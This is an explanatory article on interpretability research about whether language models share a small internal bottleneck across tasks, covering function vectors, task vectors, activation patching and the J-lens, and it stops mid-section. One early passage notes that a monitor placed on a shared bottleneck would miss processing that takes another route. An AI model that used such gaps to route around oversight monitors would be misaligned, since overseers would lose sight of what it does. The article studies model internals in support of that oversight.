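# Do language models route many different tasks through a small common bottleneck?

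## What would count as a shared bottleneck

A part of a large language model is a shared bottleneck if it is small relative to the model, many tasks use it, and those tasks cannot bypass it. The model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and after training it uses the same weights for translation, arithmetic, programming and questions about history. Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside these networks, disagree about how much machinery the tasks share. Several groups have found a small part of a model at work in many tasks at once, which may be a handful of components, a few directions in the model's internal activity, or a few dimensions of change to the weights.

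The last condition matters most in practice. If many tasks have to pass through one narrow place, overseers could learn a good deal about what the model is doing by monitoring it, and a single fault or attack there could damage many abilities at once. If the tasks only happen to share some parts, a monitor on those parts will miss any processing that takes another route.

### The parts of a transformer

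Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as keeping a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have written so far.

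Each layer has attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The MLP block then uses its neurons to transform the vector at each position separately. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each of the 12 layers has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and an MLP block of 3,072 neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

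A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of some group of directions in that space. Much of interpretability rests on the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In the classic example from word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The idea that each concept is a single direction is probably incomplete. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes that some features need two or more dimensions each and cannot be split into separate one-dimensional features.

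Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can store more than $n$ features in $n$ dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, with some interference whenever two were active together. Spaces with many dimensions leave far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The experiments used synthetic data, and the paper acknowledges that they settle little about real models. They are still a reason not to assume that a space with few dimensions holds few concepts.

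### Rank and effective dimension

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A head in GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream through a matrix of rank at most 64, so its output lies in the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions whatever the input.

For measured activity, rank is too brittle. Any trace of noise along a new axis counts as a full extra dimension. The usual substitute is an effective dimension, a count of the directions that carry most of the variation. To get one, a researcher records the residual stream on many tokens, subtracts the average, and computes the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variance along each principal axis. The participation ratio is then

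$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the eigenvalues are 4, 4, 1 and 1, the square of their sum is 100 and the sum of their squares is 34. The participation ratio is therefore 100/34, or about 2.9, although the rank is 4. With four equal eigenvalues, the ratio would be exactly 4. Adding a fifth axis with variance 0.01 would raise the rank to 5 but barely change the participation ratio.

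Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several models of the GPT-2 small class and measured the participation ratio at every layer. It fell to roughly ten, out of 768 available dimensions, in the middle of the network and rose to seventy or more by the final layer. Any bottleneck in the middle layers may be wider than ten dimensions, because the participation ratio is only a lower bound on the rank. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite a finding that if the ratio is $k$, the $k$ largest axes typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. The remaining 20 to 30% can still hold information that the model uses.

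There is also a statistical trap. Chun and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the ordinary estimate from $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons behaves like

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}.$$

If the true value is 100 and a researcher tries only 100 inputs, the estimate comes out near 50, even with unlimited neurons. Too little data always makes a representation look narrower than it is. A corrected estimator is available, and a low estimate from a few dozen prompts is suspect without such a correction.

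### What ablation and patching can show

Dimension counts are observational, so to find out what a part does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove a component or direction by setting its output to zero or to its average, then check what the model can no longer do. Patching, which is more selective, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another.

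Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some internal activations, and inserts them into the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", those activations carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test cannot reveal machinery that both need, such as the parts that deal with English or with locations in general. This is a serious limit when looking for shared machinery.

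The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a component's activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying them from the corrupted run into the working one tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting A ruins the output, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If the output needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works.

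The either-or case occurs in real models. When researchers ablated heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, other heads that had been idle began to perform the same function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A component late in the network receives the results of everything before it, so patching it may restore the answer even if it did almost none of the computation.

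Patching a subspace is more likely to mislead than patching a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can combine two unrelated ones, one whose activity tracks the concept without affecting the output, and another that can affect the output but is unrelated to the concept in normal operation. Patching along the combined direction changes the behaviour as expected, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model keeps the concept there.

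Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in causal terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A successful patch shows that intervening on a part can change behaviour on average over the prompts tested, but not that the part is necessary, much less that it is the only one. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad findings. A bottleneck claim is about the strongest reading of this kind, because it implies that no other route exists.

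### Bottlenecks by design and learned bottlenecks

Engineers build some narrow points into a model's architecture. The residual stream is one, because an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers that have to read from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the stream a "bottleneck activation".

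The best-studied case sits at the output. Write $D$ for the width of the final vector and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small $D$ is 768 and $V$ is 50,257. Stack the final vectors for many contexts into a matrix $H$ with $D$ columns, and let $W$ be the unembedding matrix, with one row of $D$ numbers per token. The table of all scores is $HW^\top$, and its rank cannot exceed $D$. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) drew the consequence: if the true log-probabilities of a language form a table of high enough rank, then no model of width $D$ can match them in every context, however good its layers are. (Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.)

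This limit prevents a narrow output from getting the whole distribution right at once, but it can still give the most likely next token its correct probability. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough for this, for a vocabulary of any size $V$. If the token vectors lie around a circle and the final vector points at the most likely token, that token has the highest score. Lengthening the final vector then raises that token's probability from $1/V$ towards 1, so some length gives the correct value.

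The main result of Godey and Artzi's March 2026 paper is that the output layer can hinder training by compressing the gradient. After each prediction, training produces a correction for each of the $V$ scores. These corrections pass back through $W$ to reach the rest of the network, and $W$ compresses them into $D$ numbers. Godey and Artzi found that this step removes 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. They also trained eight models with the same 2-billion-parameter body but output layers of different rank. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times sooner. Those two ranks were the furthest apart, and the average benchmark score differed by only about half a point between ranks 2,048 and 4,096.

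If the output layer is a bottleneck, giving a model a second way to predict tokens should help. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026) tested this by adding a small module that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position in the text. On an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol, with a vocabulary of about half a million symbols, ordinary models of 135 million parameters reached 34% accuracy, while models with the module solved the task. Blocking gradients from flowing back through the module removed most of its benefit on ordinary text. The module brought no improvement in models that read single bytes, where the vocabulary has 257 entries and is smaller than $D$. A good general test for a bottleneck is to add a route around it and check whether the new route helps only where the original one was narrow.

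None of this shows how a trained model organises its tasks, though, since the rank limit at the output also holds for a network with random weights. The disputed claims are about learned bottlenecks, where the architecture allows many separate routes but training produces a shared one. *Talking Heads* reports a small example in GPT-2, where early layers write into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream that later layers read. One of these subspaces has only three dimensions. The mechanism was first found in a single task, and the paper finds that it underlies many behaviours that involve retrieving items from the context. It is still an open question whether tasks that differ much more than these share anything comparable.

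### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The literature on shared structure makes four claims, and evidence for one often gets cited for another.

The simplest kind of shared bottleneck is a set of components, such as heads or neurons, that many tasks use. Tasks can also share activation directions, meaning that they represent information along the same directions in the residual stream, regardless of which components write it. Neither kind of sharing implies the other. A head that can write to 64 dimensions can use perpendicular directions for two different tasks, and two heads in different layers can write along the same direction because both add their output to the same residual stream.

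The claim about shared weight subspaces is about training. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a new task changes its weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a weight-difference vector. Tasks share a weight subspace if their vectors all lie near one low-dimensional subspace. This could be true even of a model that uses all of its components for every task, because the subspace describes only how fine-tuning changes the weights.

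Finally, two networks from separate training runs may represent the same concepts in matching ways. This likeness doesn't show whether either model has a narrow bottleneck, since the two could match in thousands of dimensions. It is also hard to define, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that touches it, gives a model with identical behaviour. Oskin compared two models that differed only in their random seed, aligned them by their outputs, and found their internal concepts in frames about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated frames. Anyone claiming likeness therefore has to specify which transformations are allowed before comparing the models.

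### Five tests

A part of a model deserves the name of bottleneck to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. It is small. This needs a count against the whole, such as heads out of all heads or dimensions out of the stream's width. The participation ratio can help, with the cautions above.
2. Many tasks use it, and the tasks are really different. Twenty kinds of word-pair puzzle count for less than translation, arithmetic and code.
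3. It is sufficient. Patching it from a run where the model performs a task into a run where it does not brings the performance back.
4. It is necessary. Removing it destroys the performance, and removing a random part of the same size does not. If even basic fluency collapses, the ablation may only have pushed the model into a state unlike anything in its training.
5. There is no way round it. Other components do not take over after the removal, and information that enters the model elsewhere cannot reach the output while the part is held at its normal value.

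The fourth and fifth tests overlap, but a component can pass the fourth and fail the fifth. If removing a head reduces a model's accuracy but backups restore most of it, the head matters but isn't a bottleneck. Few experiments attempt the fifth test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, includes one that does, for a model's reports about its own thoughts. A stricter version would also check whether the model can learn to bypass the component with a little further training.

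The main positions differ in which of the four claims they defend. Researchers who study in-context learning (performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights) argue that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task, and that their summed output, the function vector, can trigger the task in other contexts. The Anthropic paper argues that intermediate steps of reasoning pass through the J-space, a limited set of activations that correspond to words the model is disposed to say. Researchers who study fine-tuning argue that a model can learn a new task by adjusting only a few dimensions, and the boldest version of their claim is that many tasks share universal weight subspaces. Other researchers argue that models represent the same concepts along similar directions across languages and topics, and even across separately trained models. Critics of all these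 positions argue that tasks share general-purpose parts, but combine them in different ways and can often be performed without them.

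## The case from in-context learning: a few attention heads carry the task

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model usually answers "Yellow". The prompt never states the task, so the model has to infer it from the two examples. In-context learning is convenient for finding shared components because researchers can test dozens of tasks in the same prompt format and check whether the same parts of the model carry out each one.

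Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) argue in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model works in two stages. In their account, the earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector at the position of the last arrow, and the later layers use that vector to apply the task to the query, without going back to the examples. The model could, in principle, instead handle each query by searching the examples for a similar word and adapting its answer. They call the compressed vector a task vector, a term borrowed from fine-tuning research, where it means a vector of weight differences.

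Testing this is awkward because in an ordinary run every layer has access to both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues first ran the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", to keep the real query out of the vector, and saved the residual stream at the last arrow partway through the network. They then ran a new prompt with only the real query and an arrow, and patched in the saved vector at the same layer, so that the examples could affect the answer only through the vector. They tried this on 18 tasks (letter puzzles, translation, grammar and facts) in seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched runs kept around 80 to 90% of normal accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

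They also tested prompts whose examples conflicted with the vector. In one test, the examples changed verbs to the past tense, but the patched vector came from prompts that changed verbs to their "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers mostly follow the vector, at least on tasks this simple.

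### Extracting a function vector

In concurrent work, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined which components write the task information. The study looked only at attention heads, because only heads move information from the examples to the end of the prompt. Its main test model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads (28 layers of 16). For a task such as antonyms, the procedure was as follows.

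1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten antonym pairs and a query. Record what every head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average over the prompts. Call the average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$ $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Take other prompts and shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might sit next to "short". The examples no longer demonstrate any task.
3. Run a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$ is that head's causal indirect effect:

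$$CIE(\ell, j) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

4. Average this effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks that the model can do (18 for GPT-J), and rank the heads.
5. Add up the average outputs of the top ten heads on the antonym prompts. The sum, $v_t = \sum \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, is the antonym function vector.
6. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of an unrelated prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

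Given a single word and no examples, GPT-J with the antonym function vector added produced the opposite 48% of the time. With a cruder vector, the average of the whole residual stream over antonym prompts, it did so 24% of the time. The function vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but with the vector added it writes "finite". Across many words substituted into that sentence, the vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55%.

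Todd and colleagues repeated the extraction on more than 40 tasks and in five models of up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six representative tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals) for three of the models.

| Model | Heads summed | Shuffled examples, without and with the vector | No examples, without and with the vector |
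|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 39% → 91% | 6% → 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 33% → 91% | 7% → 57% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 52% → 97% | 8% → 84% |

These figures count only queries the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The scores with shuffled examples are probably higher because those prompts still show the format and the kind of word expected. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46% and the largest Llama 2 to 74%. The vectors barely helped GPT-J on a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment.

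The vector must set off further computation in the middle layers, rather than supply the answers itself. If it simply shifted each word by a fixed amount $a$, as in the "king" minus "man" example, then big $+\ a$ = small and small $+\ a$ = big, which is possible only if $a$ is zero. The vector's effect also falls to almost nothing when Todd and colleagues add it in the late layers, where a plain shift towards the right words ought to work best. Whatever the model knows about opposites or capital cities must therefore lie outside the vector. If this is a bottleneck, what passes through it is the identity of the task, and the much larger machinery that performs the task comes after it.

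### A common channel with varied content

When Todd and colleagues measured causal effects separately for each task, much the same heads stood out. Part of the overlap in their final set of ten comes from the method, because ranking heads by their average effect over many tasks favours heads that help with many tasks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) give cleaner evidence in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They ran the causal search separately for each of six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and the same head ranked first in all six.

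The output of these heads differs from task to task. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from a different set of examples and a different dummy query. The vectors clustered by task, with tasks of the same category close together. This evidence therefore supports shared components, the first of the four claims about shared structure. It doesn't show that the vectors for antonyms and capital cities lie along a common direction, and if they did, the two tasks would be hard for the later layers to distinguish.

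Some vectors seem to be built from reusable parts. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J, the resulting vector made the model name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly for this task and 32% for prompting with ten ordinary examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where it reached 6%, compared with 45% for ordinary examples.

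The channel is tiny as a share of attention heads, about 2% of the total, but it may not be small in dimensions. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each head can write to a 128-dimensional subspace of it. Together, the 20 heads used for that model can write to up to 2,560 dimensions, more than half the space. The function vectors may well occupy far fewer, but we can't establish that by counting heads.

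No single head is indispensable on these measurements either. The strongest head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B by less than 4. The large effects in the table come from adding the contributions of many heads.

### Function-vector heads against induction heads

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning involved induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Three of GPT-J's ten function-vector heads also behave like this on random repeated text, so the induction-head and function-vector explanations could have been about the same heads.

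Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on both behaviours and compared the top 2% for each. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated. A typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and some start out as induction heads early in training.

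To find out whether function-vector heads or induction heads matter more, Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20% of a model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to pick the heads. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over the tasks, which removes only what distinguishes one task from another. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than ablating induction heads, which lowered it more than ablating random heads.

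That comparison is hard to interpret because the two scores are correlated, so some of the top induction heads also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations without the overlapping heads. When they removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost no more accuracy than they did from random removals. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

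The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads over induction heads. Function-vector heads are scored by their causal effect on answers to prompts with examples, while induction heads are scored by their attention patterns on random tokens, so we would expect function-vector heads to matter more. More relevant to the bottleneck question, heads chosen on 26 tasks were also important for 19 held-out tasks, including four where the model has to track which attribute belongs to which entity. This is good evidence that many tasks use these heads and that performance depends on them. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to do without them after some further training.

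Earlier studies measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, the order reverses in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads hurts more than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrinks as models grow. Making use of a long text and picking up a task from examples therefore appear to be different abilities, and the function-vector heads are a common channel mainly for picking up tasks.

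### How single examples add up

A prompt with five examples has to yield one vector somehow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the heads more or less add up the examples. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only one example and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. Then they fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum,

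$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt and the same weights across a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B the fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and explained at least 87.5% of their variance. Fits like this can be misleading if the unexplained part is what matters, so Wang and colleagues also injected the fitted sums into prompts without examples. The sums recovered most of the effect of the real vectors.

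The examples don't count equally, though. In ordinary prompts, later examples get more attention. When some examples are ambiguous, the unambiguous ones get more. The pair "put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", whereas "go → went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built ten-example prompts for the past tense in which only three examples were unambiguous. When they prevented the examples from exchanging information in the earlier layers, the function-vector heads gave those three 32% of the attention that went to examples. When they allowed the exchange, the share rose to 61%.

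They then restored the exchange separately for where the heads attend and for what they copy. Most of the reliable improvement in the vector came from where the heads attend. So by the time these heads act, earlier layers have already computed what each example contains and which examples are informative. The shared heads have the fairly simple job of gathering the results. Much of the work of inferring the task happens in earlier parts of the network, which may or may not be shared.

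### Finding the heads without a causal search

The causal search takes a lot of compute because it has to patch every head separately, on many prompts. Adler and colleagues instead compare two outputs for each head. The first is the head's average output at the end of task prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". The second is an estimate of what the head would output at that final colon if it attended as it does on average over a large body of text. They subtract the second from the first, and the heads with the longest difference vectors are the candidates for carrying the task. The method needs one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

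If only a few heads could carry the task, the two searches should agree. In GPT-J, their top-ten lists share four to seven heads and work equally well. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists share only two or three, slightly more than the roughly half a head expected by chance. The table shows how often each set of ten heads triggered the task in Gemma-2-2B on prompts without examples. "Plain" sums add up the heads' average outputs, as in the original method, and "difference" sums add up the difference vectors.

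| Task | Heads in common | Causal search: plain / difference | Comparison with average text: plain / difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 57% / 82% | 79% / 76% |
| Capital city | 2–3 | 91% / 91% | 1% / 1% |
| Past tense | 3 | 47% / 87% | 96% / 93% |
| Language of a country | 2 | 27% / 40% | 40% / 37% |
| Currency | 2–3 | 7% / 38% | 0% / 0% |
| English to French | 2 | 0% / 10% | 38% / 26% |

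For capital cities and currencies, only the heads from the causal search trigger the task. For antonyms and the past tense, two nearly separate sets of heads are each sufficient, which makes it hard to call either set a bottleneck. The two sets could still lie on one route, since the comparison method picks heads in layers 6 to 9 and the causal search picks heads in layers 12 to 15, which may use the output of the earlier ones. Ablating the later set and injecting the vector from the earlier one would test this. If the model still performed the task, there would be two routes.

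In GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues found that the vector specifies even less. When they added the capital-city vector, the model named a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

### Can one vector carry a complicated task?

Hendel and colleagues cautioned that they chose simple tasks with one-token answers, and that harder tasks might need more than one vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify where a single vector stops being enough. They conjecture that a task vector works like one artificial example, made by blending the real ones. The additive fit that Wang and colleagues later found is at least compatible with this conjecture.

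The consequence is easiest to see in a simplified transformer, which learns a mapping from inputs to outputs as a matrix. With a single example, blended or not, the matrix it can build has rank one. Dong and colleagues consider two-way tasks, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". For these tasks, the matrix $W$ must satisfy both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Every output of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of one fixed vector, so $x$ and $y$ must be multiples of each other, say $y = cx$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings the matrix can perform are therefore copying its input and flipping its sign.

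Llama 7B shows the predicted pattern. These are its accuracies with ten examples and with a task vector alone:

| Task | One-way, vector alone (each direction) | Two-way, examples | Two-way, vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91%, 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and Italian | 78%, 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Singular and plural | 78%, 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% | 73% |

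On the case task, the vector gives the right letter but the right case only about half the time. The exceptions are copying, where $y = x$, and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as $y = -x$.

The failure is real, but the rank argument can't fully explain it. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so the argument, taken literally, would also rule out matching France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. Single vectors do this well in real models because the later layers already contain the pairs and the vector only has to select the relation. Todd and colleagues even have one "next item" vector that takes GPT-J from Sunday to Monday, from December to January and from "z" back to "a". A simpler guess is that the model can already compute "opposite" and "next", whereas "switch to the other case" and "translate into whichever language this isn't" require it to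 check the input first.

Under either explanation, the case-switching result counts against a strict bottleneck. The model is perfect with examples in the prompt but close to guessing between the two cases with the vector alone. Some task information must therefore normally reach the output by another route, such as later heads that attend to the examples or vectors at other positions.

Dong and colleagues tested the second possibility by injecting a different vector at every arrow in the prompt. In Llama 13B with four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with no injection, 70.4% with a single vector and 72.5% with several. The gain is small, and it comes from using several vectors to carry the task instead of one.

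Numerical tasks require more of a single vector, because the later layers can't have the answers stored. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained only to infer functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. For a linear function, the task is a whole list of coefficients that changes with every prompt. Neither function vectors nor a related kind of vector could keep the model accurate on prompts longer than any in its training. This was a harsh test, since the model had never learned to use those positions, and such a small model may not be representative.

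Saglam and colleagues instead give every head in every layer a weight, learned by gradient descent while the model stays frozen, and add a separate vector at each layer. They report that this works for both text and numerical functions. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that vectors can represent tasks, but it gives up the claim that a few heads are enough. Also, a vector fitted to produce the right answers shows only that later layers can respond to it. The model may never build such a vector on its own.

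### Instructions instead of examples

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, but people usually tell a model what they want. *Do Different Prompting Methods Yield a Common Task Representation in Language Models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that instructions and examples evoke different vectors for the same task, through partly different heads. If so, the channel found with examples would be one of several, and a task stated in words could largely bypass it.

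A defender of the shared channel can reply that different heads may still write to the same place. Wang and colleagues suggest that their account could help explain why instructions and examples complement each other, because contributions to the function vector add up. The bottleneck, if there is one, would then be in whichever components of the later layers read the combined vector. The methods described so far find the heads that write the vector but don't identify the components that read it.

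## The case from multi-step reasoning: intermediate results pass through a few word-linked directions

A function vector identifies the task, but many tasks also need an intermediate result. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can look up the number of legs. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions spiders, so if the model takes this step, it must keep the result in its activations.

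Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that intermediate results pass through the J-space. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The title alludes to a theory of human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the bottleneck question doesn't depend on that.

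### How the J-lens finds the directions

For every token in the vocabulary, the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) finds the direction in the residual stream that disposes the model to say that token. Suppose we nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at the same position and, by way of attention, at later positions $t'$. For tiny nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The matrix differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

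$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation $h$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the model's usual rescaling, and then apply the unembedding matrix $W$:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

The output is a ranked list of words. Each row of $WJ_\ell$ is the J-lens vector of one token at that layer.

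The averaging removes most effects that are specific to one context. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" in the activation raises the score of "8". It doesn't in most other texts, so the average mainly reflects how much the activation raises the model's likelihood of outputting "spider" itself, immediately or later in the text.

An older method, the logit lens, applies $W$ directly to middle-layer activations without the Jacobian, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. On a question whose hidden steps are "color", "Mars" and "red", both lenses show "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. In lower layers, the J-lens shows "color", while the logit lens shows only meaningless word fragments.

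Neel Nanda (2026) explains part of the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" immediately, before it is clear whether they will be needed. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, and the J-lens takes later words into account.

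### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole stream. The J-space is therefore restricted to activations that are weighted sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, where $k$ is typically no more than 25.

Three arrows in a plane, 120° apart, show the effect of allowing at most $k$ vectors in a combination. Any point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two of the arrows. If $k = 1$, only points along a single arrow's direction are allowed, and adding points from two different arrows usually gives a point on none of them. The allowed points form just three rays, although the arrows together span the plane. In Claude's middle layers, the J-lens vectors likewise spread over most of the stream's dimensions. If the J-space is narrow, it is because few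 of its vectors are active at once, which a count of dimensions wouldn't detect.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether Claude uses "spider" as an intermediate step in reaching "8", Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" in a matrix $V = [v_s\;\,v_a]$. They compute how much of each vector the activation $h$ contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Then they swap the two amounts. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new activation is $h + 4(v_a - v_s)$, with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation outside the plane of the two vectors doesn't change. When they make this swap at every token position, Claude answers "6" instead of "8".

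They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time swapping the intermediate result for a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fits the new intermediate became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves ("8" for "6"), so the model apparently uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. If the "ant" vector contained a little of "6" and the swap worked by inserting the answer directly, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

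When Opus 4.5 is given the arithmetic problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of its readout at successively later layers. The researchers also shifted each number by adding the difference between average activations, which doesn't involve the J-lens, and the answer changed at matching depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping 21 for 63 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 42 for 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depends on which intermediate result it replaces, so the later layers must be computing with it.

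### Whether the rest of the activation can do the same

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect an answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might do so equally well. In that case, the J-space would be one of several routes.

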